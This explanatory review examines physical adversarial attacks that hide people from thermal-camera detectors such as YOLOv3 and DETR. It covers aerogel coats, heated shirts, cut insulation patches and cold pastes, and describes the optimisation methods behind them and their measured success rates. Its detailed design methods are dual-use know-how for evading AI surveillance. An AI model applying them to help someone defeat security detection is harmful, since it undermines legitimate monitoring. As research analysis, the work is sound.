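The group used aerogel again for its 2026 clothing, this time hiding the pieces inside an ordinary-looking coat. The group says the pattern remains visible in infrared because infrared can penetrate the cloth. But ordinary fabric lets little long-wave infrared through, so it is more likely that the insulation keeps the fabric in front of it cool. The optimiser previously designed a repeating tile. It now moves and rotates identical dark squares on a three-dimensional model of a dressed person, so it can account for where each square ends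 up on the body.

Eight volunteers wore three kinds of coat: this optimised one, one with randomly placed aerogel and an ordinary one. They turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The group took 6,000 images from 100 videos, 2,000 for each kind of coat, and tested them on YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv3. The ASR was 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors for the optimised coat, 26.53% and 23.03% for the random one, and 7.12% and 8.38% for the ordinary one. At an ASR of 80%, the detector still found the wearer in one frame out of five, which matters for a camera that films continuously.

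In the additional tests, the coat's ASR at 5 metres stayed above 77% from every angle, so the three-dimensional model largely solved the problem of the weak side view. The ASR was above 78% from 3 to 8 metres but fell quickly beyond that, because the squares shrink to a few blurred pixels. The design process may explain part of this limit, since the simulated camera stood only 2.5 to 5 metres from the person and the optimiser never processed the smaller figures seen from farther away.

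Posture mattered even more than angle. Standing volunteers went undetected 81% of the time with their arms hanging down, but only 61% of the time with their arms crossed in front of the pattern. For seated volunteers, crossing their arms lowered the rate from 78% to 56%. The simulated person had always stood upright with lowered arms. Time made less difference, with the ASR falling from 83% to 78% over five hours of wear.

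Researchers elsewhere have continued to use heat. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), heaters inside a black T-shirt switch on to reveal a coloured pattern and also produce a pattern for the thermal camera. The paper reports success above 80% in settings such as a street, a lift and a shopping mall. Its corresponding authors, Tingsong Jiang and Wen Yao of the Academy of Military Science, present the shirt as a way for citizens to protect their privacy. Tsinghua researchers have also moved on to fooling both visible-light and thermal cameras, with the clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026).

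### How much of the effect comes from simply covering the body?

The optimised arrangement accounts for only part of an AP drop of 34 or 64 points. Subtracting the drop in the control condition gives a rough estimate of that part.

| Design | Test | AP drop, optimised | AP drop, control | Difference | Share of the whole drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | Digital | 64.12 | 29.69 (blank) | 34.43 | 54% |
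| Bulb board | Physical | 34.48 | 14.91 (blank) | 19.57 | 57% |
| Aerogel clothing | Digital | 87.7 | 57.9 (random) | 29.8 | 34% |
| Aerogel clothing | Physical | 64.6 | 28.3 (random) | 36.3 | 56% |
| Heated clothing | Digital | 66.33 | 31.33 (random) | 35.00 | 53% |
| Heated clothing | Physical | 43.95 | 19.21 (random) | 24.74 | 56% |

In all three physical trials, a little over half of the drop came from the design and the rest from putting something on or in front of the person. These shares are similar partly by chance, because the trials used different controls. The bulb-board trial used a blank board, which gives off no heat, and did not test randomly placed hot bulbs. Its 57% therefore includes any effect that random placement would have had. The clothing trials did test random arrangements, so their figures are better evidence that the arrangement itself matters.

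The 64.6 points in the 2022 trial can be broken down by comparing its four outfits. Of these points, 4.0 also occurred with ordinary clothes. Insulating everything added 18.8, scattering the insulation at random added another 5.5, and arranging it well added 36.3. This breakdown is arithmetic more than an explanation of what happens in the network, because the random pattern covers less of the body than the full insulation does and the steps don't strictly build on one another. But it does show that a blotchy pattern as such contributed almost nothing.

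Optimising the design accounted for much the same share of the total drop in AP in all three cases, but the size of its effect differed. Random aerogel left YOLOv3 with an AP of about 72%, and the optimised arrangement halved that to 35%. Optimised heaters lowered AP to 56%, from 81% with random heaters, a relative reduction of about 31%. For the bulb board, the relative reduction was 23%, from 85% to 66%. By this measure, the aerogel design was clearly the best of the three and the board the weakest.

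The random aerogel pattern kept half its digital effect in the physical test, while the optimised one kept about three quarters. We would expect this difference if the method works, because only the optimised pattern was designed to survive stretching and cropping. The digital test alone would have suggested that two thirds of the effect came from covering the body.

The benefit of optimising the design also depends on how much of the person is covered. Wei and colleagues tested this in software by adding warm and cold blocks to people in the FLIR images. With two medium-sized blocks, YOLOv5 had an AP of 91.0% under random placement and 70.3% under optimised placement. With seven large blocks, random placement alone reduced AP to 25.2%, and optimisation reduced it to 5.9%. Most of the loss with the large blocks therefore came from the area they covered. A very high success rate for a large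 garment is weak evidence that optimisation helped unless the same trial includes a garment with a random design and the same coverage.

The 2026 coat did better on this test. Indoors, the optimised coat reached an ASR of 80.11% and the random coat 26.53%, so the arrangement accounts for two thirds of the optimised coat's ASR. Outdoors, it accounts for 70%. This rules out insulation alone as the reason the volunteers went undetected. It doesn't prove that the newer design method is superior, because ASR and AP are different measures and the detectors also differed.

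### Detectors the pattern was not made for

All these results come from white-box attacks, and transfer to other detectors was poor at first. In software tests, the bulb pattern designed on YOLOv3 lowered that detector's AP by 64.12 points, but lowered Cascade R-CNN's by only 11.60 and RetinaNet's by 25.86. A blank patch lowered YOLOv3's AP by 29.69 points. The study gives no blank-patch figures for the other two detectors, but their drops were smaller than that, so covering the body might explain them entirely.

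The group then designed a new pattern against an ensemble of YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. This raised the digital drops to 35.28 for Cascade R-CNN and 46.95 for RetinaNet. With a physical board, the drops were 21.67 and 25.17. Cascade R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN, though, so the ensemble already included a closely related detector.

Even with an ensemble design, the 2022 clothing lowered the AP of Deformable DETR, a detector built on the attention mechanism of transformers, by only 16.2 points. This was a smaller drop than full insulation caused in YOLOv3. One plausible reason is that attention lets the network combine evidence from the head, the legs and the surroundings, which the clothing does not alter. According to the abstract of the 2023 study, the heated clothing transferred well to unseen "CNN models" (convolutional networks such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN). The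 abstract contains no such claim about transformers.

The 2026 results suggest that transformers were not especially resistant to these attacks. When Zhu and colleagues designed their pattern on YOLOv9 alone, its digital ASR was 30% against DETR and 26% against DINO, another transformer detector. Randomly placed squares had reached 38% against YOLOv9, so the pattern's effect on the transformers may again have come mostly from covering the person. When the group designed the pattern on an ensemble of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, the ASR rose to 81% against DETR and 70% against DINO. In the physical trial, the coat made from the ensemble design reached 68% against YOLOv8 and 57% against DINO, compared with 19% against DINO for the coat designed on YOLOv9.

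The earlier patterns probably failed on transformers because no transformer was used to design them. An attacker with no access to a camera's software can therefore still do fairly well by guessing what type of network it runs and including a similar one in the ensemble. Each of the nine detectors in the 2026 transfer test was similar in type to one of the three used for the design. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often those nine detectors missed people in the random coat, so it is unknown how much of the 57% or 68% comes from the arrangement.

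## Can one cut piece of insulation do the same?

One cut piece can work from the front and at short range. In 2023 the Beihang group used a single piece of aerogel, made in half an hour, to hide a person from YOLOv3 in more than nine frames out of ten. The piece protects only the side it is on, and it worked less well at 6 metres than at 4. Researchers at the Army Engineering University in Nanjing and at Xi'an Jiaotong University have since changed how the optimiser finds the patch's outline. The Xi'an patch works best beyond 25 metres and does badly closer to the camera.

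### Choosing a place and an outline

Wei and colleagues at Beihang started from the observation that aerogel attached to a person had almost the same grey value throughout in a thermal image. An attacker therefore cannot design a pattern inside the patch and can choose only its position and outline.

Position and outline are different kinds of variable, which makes them awkward to optimise together. The group got round this by treating every pixel on the body as a candidate for covering. A mask M holds one number per pixel, 1 for covered and 0 for bare, and the altered image is

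x_adv = x · (1 − M) + x̂ · M

where x is the original image, x̂ is the fixed grey value of the insulation, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. If a point on the chest has a grey value of 200 and aerogel has 60, setting M to 1 there turns 200 into 60. Once the optimiser has decided which pixels are 1, it has settled the place and the outline at the same time.

As with the cells of the Tsinghua clothing, M can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search. At M = 0.5 the point on the chest would have a grey value of 130, which neither the body nor the aerogel produces. The optimiser may also scatter the covered pixels all over the body, and nobody could cut such a pattern from one sheet. The quantity that Wei and colleagues minimise therefore has two extra terms:

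L = L_attack + λ₁ · L_binary + λ₂ · L_agg

L_attack is the highest confidence score among the detector's boxes, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

L_binary pushes the mask towards zeros and ones. It sums all the mask values, so covering a pixel always adds to the loss, and pixels that contribute little to the attack fall to 0. For pixels above a set level, it also penalises the squared distance from 1, which drives them up to full coverage.

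L_agg keeps the patch in one piece. It uses the local clustering coefficient, a measure from network research of how many of a person's friends are friends with each other. A pixel's "friends" are the eight pixels around it. A neighbour counts only if it is covered, and it counts for more if the pixels next to it in the ring are covered too. Applied to a finished mask, the formula gives a pixel on a straight edge half the score of one deep inside the patch, and a pixel at a right-angled corner a quarter. A pixel in a line one pixel wide scores nothing. The optimisation favours a high average score, and therefore a solid block over strips or dots. The group also blurs the mask slightly and scales each update by the result, which removes the last stray pixels.

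Making the pattern simple enough to cut out lowered the ASR in software by only about six percentage points. With L_attack alone, the ASR was 100% and the mask resembled a QR code, similar to the pattern on the Tsinghua clothing. Adding L_binary turned the mask into grainy dots, with an ASR of 99.6%. Adding L_agg as well gathered the dots into one clear shape, with an ASR of 93.6%.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the attack's success depended on the position or the shape. When they moved the optimised shape to five random positions, the average ASR fell from 93.6% to 59.68%. When they kept the optimised position but used squares, triangles and other simple shapes, it was 54.16%. With neither the optimised shape nor the optimised position, it was 0%, so merely covering part of the person had no effect in this software test. In the clothing trials, by contrast, randomly arranged aerogel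 lowered AP by 28 points, but the clothing covered far more of the body.

On the FLIR images, the patch lowered YOLOv3's AP to 12.05%. Wei and colleagues report 12.30% for the Tsinghua clothing and 35.88% for the bulb board, and present their method as the best of the three. But the comparison favours the patch, because their published algorithm produces a mask for the person in a single image. The Tsinghua clothing needed one pattern that worked on many people and under many random distortions, which is much harder to find. The near tie therefore suggests that the clothing pattern is stronger.

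### Four metres from the camera

For the physical trial, the group fixed a piece of aerogel to a person and filmed each condition for 20 seconds, which gave about 200 frames. The person stood indoors, 4 metres from the camera and facing it, unless the condition required otherwise. The confidence threshold was 0.5.

| Condition | ASR |
|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 94.67% |
| Turned 10° to either side | 92.04% |
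| Turned 20° | 89.05% |
| Turned 30° | 83.38% |
| 6 metres away instead of 4 | 77.25% |
| Sitting instead of standing | 76.70% |
| Outdoors | 87.70% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that these changes have a relatively small impact. That is fair for angle, since the rate fell only 11 points over 30 degrees. But moving the camera back by 2 metres lowered the rate by 17 points, and the trial did not go beyond 6 metres. If the rate kept falling at that pace, the patch would be nearly useless at 15 metres, although two distances are too few for a forecast. Sitting down changes the outline of the body and probably shifts the patch relative to the head and legs, so a patch designed for a standing figure was bound to lose some of its effect.

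The trial also lacks the control that made the clothing results convincing. Wei and colleagues report no physical ASR for a plain square of aerogel or for the optimised shape in the wrong place. The digital comparison suggests that both would do much worse, but the random aerogel clothing showed that physical results can differ considerably from simulated ones. The 200 frames were also filmed within 20 seconds, so they are nearly identical. They are better evidence of how steadily the patch worked on one occasion than of how it would work on another person or another day.

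The group compared its patch with the 2022 clothing, using Zhu and colleagues' published figures and the same threshold of 0.7. At 5 metres, the patch did better from the front and about equally well at angles of up to 30 degrees. From 3 to 6 metres, the two performed similarly.

Wei and colleagues put the production time at about 0.5 hours for the patch and 10 hours for the clothing, so they claim the patch takes only 5% of the time. The patch does save time, because making the clothing involves printing, tailoring, and cutting and gluing many small blocks. Ten hours even looks low beside the 15 days that the Tsinghua group later reported. But the clothing works from all sides, while one patch covers an arc of about 60 degrees. Wei and colleagues suggest that at least six patches around the body could protect a person from every direction. Six patches would take 3 hours to make, or 30% of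 the time they give for the clothing, and nobody in this trial wore six. At most angles the camera would see parts of two patches at once, which the optimisation did not cover.

The patch has the advantage of versatility. The group used the same method on a vehicle, with an ASR of 92.8%. The journal version of the study, *Infrared Adversarial Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations in the Physical World* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2024), extended it to visible-light detectors. If the material contrasts with its surroundings in both infrared and visible images, its outline looks the same in each, so one patch can attack both kinds of detector at once.

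### When the requirements compete

A sum with fixed weights is an unreliable way to balance three aims. Early in the search, the person's score is high and the mask has many half-covered pixels. Later, the score may be low while the patch is still in pieces, or the patch may be neat while the detector still finds the person. A value of λ₂ that suits one of these situations can be wrong for the next. If it is too low, the patch breaks into pieces, and if it is too high, the optimiser settles on a neat patch that has no effect on detection. The best balance can also differ from image to image.

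Yong and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong had a similar problem when they applied the Beihang method to a different set of thermal images. The shapes were visibly fragmented, even though L_agg is meant to prevent this, possibly because weights tuned on the FLIR images did not suit the new ones. But they were testing a rival method, so they had less reason than its inventors to look for better weights.

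The Army Engineering University group, in a paper revised in March 2026, replaces the fixed weights with ones that shift during the search towards whichever objective is hardest to meet at that moment. For instance, if the patch is already compact but the person still scores 0.8, the next updates concentrate on lowering the score.

The method also has two projection steps. In constrained optimisation, a projection replaces a design that breaks a rule with the nearest one that obeys it. Unlike a penalty term, which lets the optimiser break the rule if it gains enough elsewhere, a projection ensures that the design obeys the rule, so the rule no longer has to be weighted against the other objectives.

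In software, the Nanjing patch had an ASR of 75.08% and cut the detector's AP to 36.18%. Its weakest result was against DETR, which is related to the transformer detector that had largely withstood the 2022 clothing. In the physical trial, the ASR was 98.5% from the front, at least 84.5% at 30 degrees to either side and 90.5% outdoors. These rates are well above the digital one, although attacks usually succeed less often in physical trials than in software.

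All three physical figures are slightly higher than Beihang's for the same conditions, by 3.8, 1.1 and 2.8 points. The figures themselves are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would be consistent with counting 200 frames per condition, as Beihang did. If so, the lead is between two and eight frames out of 200, and separate trials with different people and rooms could easily differ by that much. Adaptive weights are a sensible answer to a real problem, but these numbers don't show that they produce a better patch.

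### An outline made of rotating terms

Yixing Yong and four co-authors work at Xi'an Jiaotong, a civilian university. Four of the five are in information and communications engineering, and one is in physics. The National Natural Science Foundation, Sichuan province's science foundation and the university funded their work. Yong and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

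Yong and colleagues argue that earlier designers had to choose between describing shapes well and searching for them well. A pixel mask like Beihang's works with gradients, but it describes an outline crudely and needs extra terms to keep it in one piece. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), also from Beihang, instead draws a smooth curve through a small number of movable points. Yong and colleagues point out that no gradient runs from the detector's score back to those points. The designers therefore used an evolutionary search, which tries many variants, keeps the best and varies them again. An attack on visible-light images had combined gradients with an explicit outline by measuring the patch's radius in each direction from a centre. This rules out any shape in which a straight line from the centre would cross the edge more than once, such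 as a hook or a horseshoe.

The Xi'an method describes the outline as a Fourier series:

F(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

As t runs from 0 to 2π, the point F(t) travels once round the outline. The real part of F(t) is the point's horizontal position, and the imaginary part is its vertical position. Each term is an arrow that turns k times, backwards if k is negative, and the coefficient cₖ sets its length and starting direction. Every arrow returns to its starting direction, so the curve always closes.

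The coefficient c₀ only moves the shape. With c₁ = 3 and c₋₁ = 1, the sum is an ellipse 8 units wide and 4 high. With c₁ = 3 and c₋₂ = 0.5, it is a rounded triangle whose distance from the centre rises to 3.5 at the three corners and falls to 2.5 between them. Higher terms add finer bumps and hollows. The group normally stops at K = 6, so 13 complex coefficients, or 26 real numbers, define the patch, compared with 10,000 values for a 100 × 100 pixel mask.

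The detector takes an image as input, so the software has to turn the coefficients into a filled shape. It does this by calculating a winding number for every pixel, which is the number of times the outline goes round it. For a simple curve, the number is 1 inside and 0 outside. An exact winding number would jump from 1 to 0 at the edge and give the optimiser no gradient to follow. The software therefore approximates it by adding up contributions from a finite number of points along the curve, which makes the value change gradually for pixels very near the edge. The optimiser can then use these pixels to calculate how the detector's score changes with each of the 26 coefficients. If covering a little more of the left shoulder would lower the score, it adjusts the coefficients so that the outline bulges there. Where the curve crosses itself, the winding number can be 2 or negative, and the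 software treats those areas as covered.

The curve can't break into separate dots, so L_agg is unnecessary. Yong and colleagues keep the penalty on the patch's area and add another that applies when the higher coefficients grow too large relative to c₁ and c₋₁. Without the second penalty, the outline tends to become spiky and hard to cut.

Finer terms help up to a point. The patch lowered YOLOv3's average confidence score by 0.32 with K = 3, 0.72 with K = 6 and 0.78 with K = 10. A smooth blob is evidently not enough, but most of the benefit comes from fairly coarse features. This agrees with an earlier study from the same group, *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025). For each of 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs, that study used the method to find a plain shape that image classifiers would assign to the category. Seven networks responded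 to shape alone, without colour or texture. Making a network detect an object that isn't there differs from making it miss a person, but both depend on how much the network relies on outlines.

To compare the patch with earlier shapes, the group selected about 120 pedestrians that the detector recognised most confidently from LLVIP, a dataset of paired visible and thermal images. The Fourier patch covered about 12% of the box around each person and had the highest ASR at every threshold. The Beihang patch with the smooth curve reached about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6, so it had lowered most scores only slightly. This is a good argument for combining explicit outlines with gradients, although the Beihang designers had the harder task of also fooling a visible-light detector.

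The Fourier attack reduced YOLOv3's AP only to 91%, whereas the pixel-mask patch reduced it to 12% in Beihang's own test. Yong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to earlier studies leaving out low-scoring boxes when they calculated AP. The Fourier attack also lowers scores without moving the boxes, which by itself may have little effect on AP. Patches designed against RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN reduced those detectors' AP to 30% and 21%.

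### Better at 40 metres than at 20

The group cut its patch from a sheet of foil-faced insulation and filmed a person walking towards the camera with it, from 45 metres away to 15. The Beihang and Tsinghua trials used much shorter ranges. The table gives the ASR against YOLOv3 at three confidence thresholds.

| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
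| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The patch became less effective as the person approached, whereas the aerogel clothing and the Beihang patch became less effective with distance. Yong and colleagues explain that the detector picks up more detail of the body at close range. The design process may also have contributed, because they optimised the shape on a single image and varied the size of the patch only slightly. The patch may therefore suit people who appear about as large as the one in that image. One large shape should remain effective at a distance better than the clothing does because, according to Chen and colleagues, fine grids and stripes blur together when a low-resolution thermal camera films them from far away.

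Distance makes people harder to detect, so some of the misses behind the 100% figure at 35 to 45 metres might have occurred without the patch. In the group's other scenes, at 20 to 40 metres, a second person without a patch stood next to the carrier, and the detector found that person consistently. Distance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but the study doesn't report a miss rate for the second person, so its contribution can't be subtracted.

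At a confidence threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 still detected the person carrying the patch in about nine frames out of ten, even at the longest range. In the group's software examples, the patch had pushed every score below 0.1. The physical patch typically left a score between 0.1 and 0.5, which hides a person from a system with ordinary settings but not from one whose operator lowers the threshold and accepts more false alarms.

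Movement lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in further tests at 20 metres. At a threshold of 0.5, the ASR was 96% for a person standing still at night, 98% with different clothing and 100% with the patch on the person's back. It fell to 74% when the person moved, 48% when the camera shook and 44% when the camera moved. At a threshold of 0.3, the ASR was no higher than 48% in any of the six conditions. People in front of a security camera are usually walking, so the lower figures are more relevant to surveillance.

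These tests took place at 10 °C at night and 18 °C by day, when insulation stands out clearly against a warm body. To test lower contrast, Yong and colleagues gave the simulated patch a series of lighter greys. The ASR fell steadily as the patch became lighter, though some effect remained at 80% of full brightness. But they optimised a new outline for each grey, so the study does not test how well a patch cut for a cool evening would work on a hot afternoon.

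## What can be done without access to the detector's internals?

An attacker without access to a detector's parameters cannot calculate a gradient but can still find a pattern by trial and error if the detector returns a confidence score for every image. Since 2023, teams in Wuhan, Chengdu, Xi'an and Karamay have tried this, mostly with warm or cold pastes worn on the body or under clothing. In physical trials, the main designs hid people from YOLOv3 in 61% to 96% of frames on average, at distances of up to 11 metres. None of the paste trials tested randomly placed pastes for comparison, and most of the reported rates are for the same detector used to find the design.

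### Searching by score alone

The gradient shows which way to change every pixel, so it can guide thousands of changes at once, while a score is a single number for the whole image. An attacker working by trial and error therefore needs a pattern that a few numbers can describe. Two curved strips, for example, take twelve numbers, because each curve has three points with two coordinates each.

The software starts with a population of random candidates, pastes each one onto a stored image of a person and submits each result to the detector as one query. It uses the detector's scores to generate new candidates and repeats the process until the person's score falls below the threshold or the query budget runs out.

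The most common method in these studies is particle swarm optimisation, in which the candidates move through the range of possible patterns like a flock. Suppose the only choice is how high to put one cold strip on the body, from 0 at the feet to 100 at the top of the head. One candidate has just moved up from 60 to 70, and the detector's score rose from 0.70 to 0.80, so the candidate's own best position is still 60. The best position that any candidate has found is 40, with a score of 0.50. With the weights that Hu and Shi use for their curves, the next move is

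0.9 × 10 + 0.8 × (60 − 70) + 0.7 × (40 − 70) = 9 − 8 − 21 = −20

The first term is momentum from the last move, the second pulls the candidate back towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best position. The candidate moves down to 50. If the score there is 0.45, position 50 becomes the swarm's new best, and the other candidates start moving towards it. A real search does the same calculation for each number that describes the pattern.

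Other teams use evolutionary methods, which need only the detector's scores. A genetic algorithm encodes each pattern as a string of zeros and ones, swaps sections between candidates and occasionally flips a digit. Differential evolution changes one candidate by adding part of the difference between two others.

Most of these studies run a new search for every image, so their digital ASR is the share of images for which the software found a working pattern within the search limit. As with the Beihang patch, this is an easier test than finding one pattern that works for everybody, and a person wearing cold pastes can't rearrange them for every frame.

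### Warming and cooling pastes

Wei and colleagues in Wuhan and Tokyo built their HOTCOLD Block from warming pastes, which look bright in infrared, and cooling pastes, which look dark. Each block is a square of nine cells. Particle swarm optimisation chooses which cells to fill and where on the body to put the blocks, so it searches over only about twenty numbers. It minimises the detector's score for the person plus a penalty that applies when a new candidate covers more area than the previous one.

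In software, the team's chosen configuration lowered the AP of YOLOv5 from 94.8% to 43.0%, with an ASR of 40.4%. The study has two random controls. The simpler one let blocks overlap, so they could cover less of the body. The fairer one spread them out, and with the same number and size of blocks it lowered AP to 74.7%, with an ASR of 23.9%. The search therefore made a difference at moderate coverage. With seven large blocks, it had no advantage over the fairer control, which lowered AP to 5.7%, compared with 5.9% for optimised blocks.

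The physical trial used only 112 images, taken at up to 4 metres with a 160 × 120 pixel phone-mounted camera. The attack success rate was over 90% at 1 and 2 metres but fell to around 34% farther away, where the camera no longer resolved the shape of the blocks. The team concedes that blocks disappear from view when the wearer turns. It did not film anyone wearing randomly placed pastes.

Two Chengdu studies later repeated the attack to compare it with their own designs. Its physical ASR was 64.8% in one and 51.6% in the other, and its searches took 694 queries on average. These results may understate the attack's performance, since researchers have little reason to optimize an older method that competes with their own. The gap between the two ASRs also shows how much the result of a physical trial depends on who runs it.

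### Blocks, curves, ellipses and grids

Researchers at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China mostly looked for simpler shapes that need fewer queries. Hu and colleagues used separate rectangular blocks and searched for the position, length and angle of each. Hu and Shi replaced the blocks with two cold curves. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi and colleagues tried lines, triangles and ellipses. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) describes a grid of 64 cells, each cold or empty. The grid repeats around the inside of the clothing so that a camera sees part of it from any side.

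All the figures in the table are for YOLOv3.

| Design | Search method | Average queries | Digital ASR | Average physical ASR | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and cold blocks | Differential evolution | 473 | 49% | 87% | 3.8–8.6 m |
| Two cold curves | Particle swarm | 68 | 95% | 67% | 4.8–8.4 m |
| One cold ellipse | Particle swarm | 2.6 | 100% | 96% | 2–6 m |
| Cold grid | Genetic algorithm | 118 | 80% | 92% | 6–11 m |

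The ellipse looks like the best design, but its results raise doubts about the whole approach. Its search ends after two or three queries, when the candidates are still random, so almost any ellipse of the permitted size apparently works. The detector therefore probably misses the person because a large cold area covers the torso. Hu and Shi obtained a similar result with a plain circle, which reached a digital ASR of 97.2% after 21 queries, compared with 94.8% for the curves they describe as the most effective shape.

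Coverage can't be the whole explanation. In the physical trial, the ellipse alone had an attack success rate of 96.2%, but an ellipse combined with a triangle had only 46.6%. If covering more of the body always helped, the combination should have done at least as well, unless its shapes were smaller.

Optimising the blocks raised the digital ASR only slightly, from 44.6% for random blocks of the same number and size to 49.2%. It had a larger effect on AP, which was 57.4% with random blocks and 39.8% with optimised ones. For the grid, a random search that tried many patterns on each image and kept the best succeeded on 58.6% of images, compared with 80% for the genetic algorithm.

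The grid's query count also suggests that many of its successes were due to luck. The budget was 500 queries per image. If the 20% of searches that failed used all of it, they account for 100 of the 117.5 queries in the overall average, and successful searches averaged only about 22. The algorithm begins with 50 random candidates, so more than half of the successes must have come from those candidates, before the algorithm had improved any of them.

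The physical trial of the grid was the most thorough of the four. Tiliwalidi and colleagues filmed the wearer from twelve directions at each of six distances. The ASR was 100% in 34 of the 72 combinations and never fell below 49%. Hu and colleagues put their blocks on the front, side and back and tested 28 combinations, where the lowest ASR was 40.8%. The curves gave erratic results, with an ASR of 28% at 5.4 metres but 100% at 7.8 metres. Distance alone is unlikely to cause such a jump, so small differences in posture or in how the pastes sat on the body probably mattered too.

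A detector can still pick up the wearer when the ASR is 100%. For wearers seen from the front at 3.8 metres, Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 100% and an AP of 58.7%. As with the bulb board, an AP that high means that YOLOv3 was still drawing boxes on most of the wearers, with scores too low to count as detections in the ASR, unless other people in the images raised the AP.

The blocks and the grid did better in physical trials than in software, while the Tsinghua designs did worse. The test images are probably one reason. Hu and Shi point out that the stored street scenes show varied people against complicated backgrounds, while the people in their own films look similar and stand in front of simple backgrounds. The pastes themselves may also have an effect, however they are arranged. Without a film of someone wearing randomly placed pastes, we can't tell how much the layout contributed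 to the 87% or 92%.

How well cold pastes work also depends on the weather. The ones in these studies stay at about 24 °C, well below skin temperature. On a cold evening, the outside of a coat is cooler than that, so a patch underneath would show little contrast or might even look bright. None of the teams reports results by air temperature.

### Laying a patch one block at a time

Zhou and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The software builds a patch step by step, each time moving to a neighbouring cell and laying a block in one of two greys. If the detector's score for the person falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after a step, the reward is 0.2, and if the score rises, the reward is negative. Over many images, the software learns a rule for placing the next block, whereas a swarm search would only find a layout. Because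 the blocks touch, they form a single patch that is easier to position than scattered pastes. The two kinds of block differ in emissivity, so they need neither power nor cooling and don't wear off after a few hours.

In digital tests, the patch lowered YOLOv5's average precision from 95.7% to 45.4%, with an attack success rate of 68.3%. The abstract gives no query count and no random control. For the physical test, it states only that fooling the detector is "also possible", which is weaker evidence than the trials with hundreds of frames.

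### One cold pattern for everyone

In March 2026, Chengyin Hu's group in Karamay addressed the problem of having to design attacks for one image at a time. *Thermal Topology Collapse* introduces the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), which uses the same cold pattern for every wearer. Like the Tsinghua group's method for its bulb board, UPPA minimises the average score over all the people in the data set, but it uses a particle swarm instead of gradients.

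The pattern is a grid of cold and empty cells with curved edges. One number per edge sets how far a control point moves in or out to bend the edge. The designers limit this movement to 45% of a cell's width so that neighbouring edges cannot cross. The curve moves half as far as its control point, so an edge shifts by at most 22.5% of the cell's width.

The argument for smooth shapes is that thermal cameras blur fine detail. A pattern that depends on sharp corners may work on one person at one distance but fail when the cloth folds or the person walks away. Broad curves are less affected by these changes, and describing the pattern with only a few numbers makes it harder to fit it too closely to one silhouette. According to the study, the cold areas break up the continuous warm outline that a detector relies on.

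The software tests support part of this. The attack success rate against YOLOv3 was 52.2% with straight edges and 62.4% with simple curves. More complicated curves lowered it to between 39% and 47%, which the study attributes to fragmented shapes. But more complicated curves can in principle reproduce every simple one, so a perfect search would have done at least as well with them. The drop suggests that the swarm search handled the extra parameters poorly. A random search reached 55.4%, so the swarm search added only seven percentage points to reach 62.4%.

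Cold contrast seems to explain only a small part of UPPA's digital result. A pattern that works because it is cold should lose its effect when its grey level matches the body's. The ASRs of the blocks and the grid fell to about 28% when their grey level came close to that of a typical pedestrian. But UPPA's ASR barely changed, from 62.4% for black to 58% and 60% at the two grey levels on either side of a typical pedestrian's. Perhaps the flat grey cells erase shading inside the body that the detector relies on.

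The main test covered nine detectors and five thermal image data sets. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 52.6% on M3FD, a data set with varied weather, to 77.9% on MFNet. Individual results ranged from 12.8% for DETR on M3FD to 97.2% for Mask R-CNN on LLVIP. The designers searched for a separate pattern for each of the 45 combinations, so each pattern is "universal" only in that it applies to all the people in one data set, for one detector.

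A second test kept the detector the same and applied the pattern designed on FLIR images to four other data sets. For YOLOv3, the ASR was 62.4% on FLIR, 77.0% on MFNet and 34.3% on M3FD. The study's average of 51.75% includes the FLIR images used for the design. On the four unseen data sets alone, the average was 49.1%, so the pattern worked on about half of the people it was not fitted to. For another detector, YOLOX, the pattern designed on FLIR had an ASR of 94.3% on LLVIP, while the one designed for LLVIP reached only 53.5%. This gap of about 40 points suggests that the search for a pattern on LLVIP worked poorly.

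In the physical trial, the group filmed wearers outdoors at seven distances and tested 232 images on YOLOv3. The attack success rate was 100% up to 6.0 metres, 85.3% at 8.4 metres and 92.59% overall. This is strong evidence that a fixed pattern of cold patches can work at short range, but much weaker evidence that one pattern suits everyone, because the study gives results by distance and not by wearer. The study also reports no trial with an unpatterned cold sheet or randomly placed patches.

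### What "black-box" can mean

In these papers, "black-box" can mean querying the target detector, transferring a pattern to an unseen detector, or using one pattern for everybody. The evidence for each is different.

Someone who owns the same product as the target might be able to query it hundreds of times, but a person walking past a security camera can't, because the camera returns no score. All the digital rates in the table and the 45 results for UPPA come from searches that rely on such queries. The physical trials have the same problem, since their headline figures come from testing YOLOv3 on patterns found by searching on YOLOv3.

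Transfer attacks need no access to the target detector, but they work less well. Among images in which the blocks fooled YOLOv3, they also fooled Faster R-CNN in 32.4% and DETR in 19.9%. For the curves, the rates were 29.1% and 3.9%. Designing the blocks against four detectors together raised their ASR to 78.7% on Libra R-CNN and 71.3% on Mask R-CNN, much as an ensemble improved the Tsinghua clothing. Both detectors are closely related to Faster R-CNN, one of the four.

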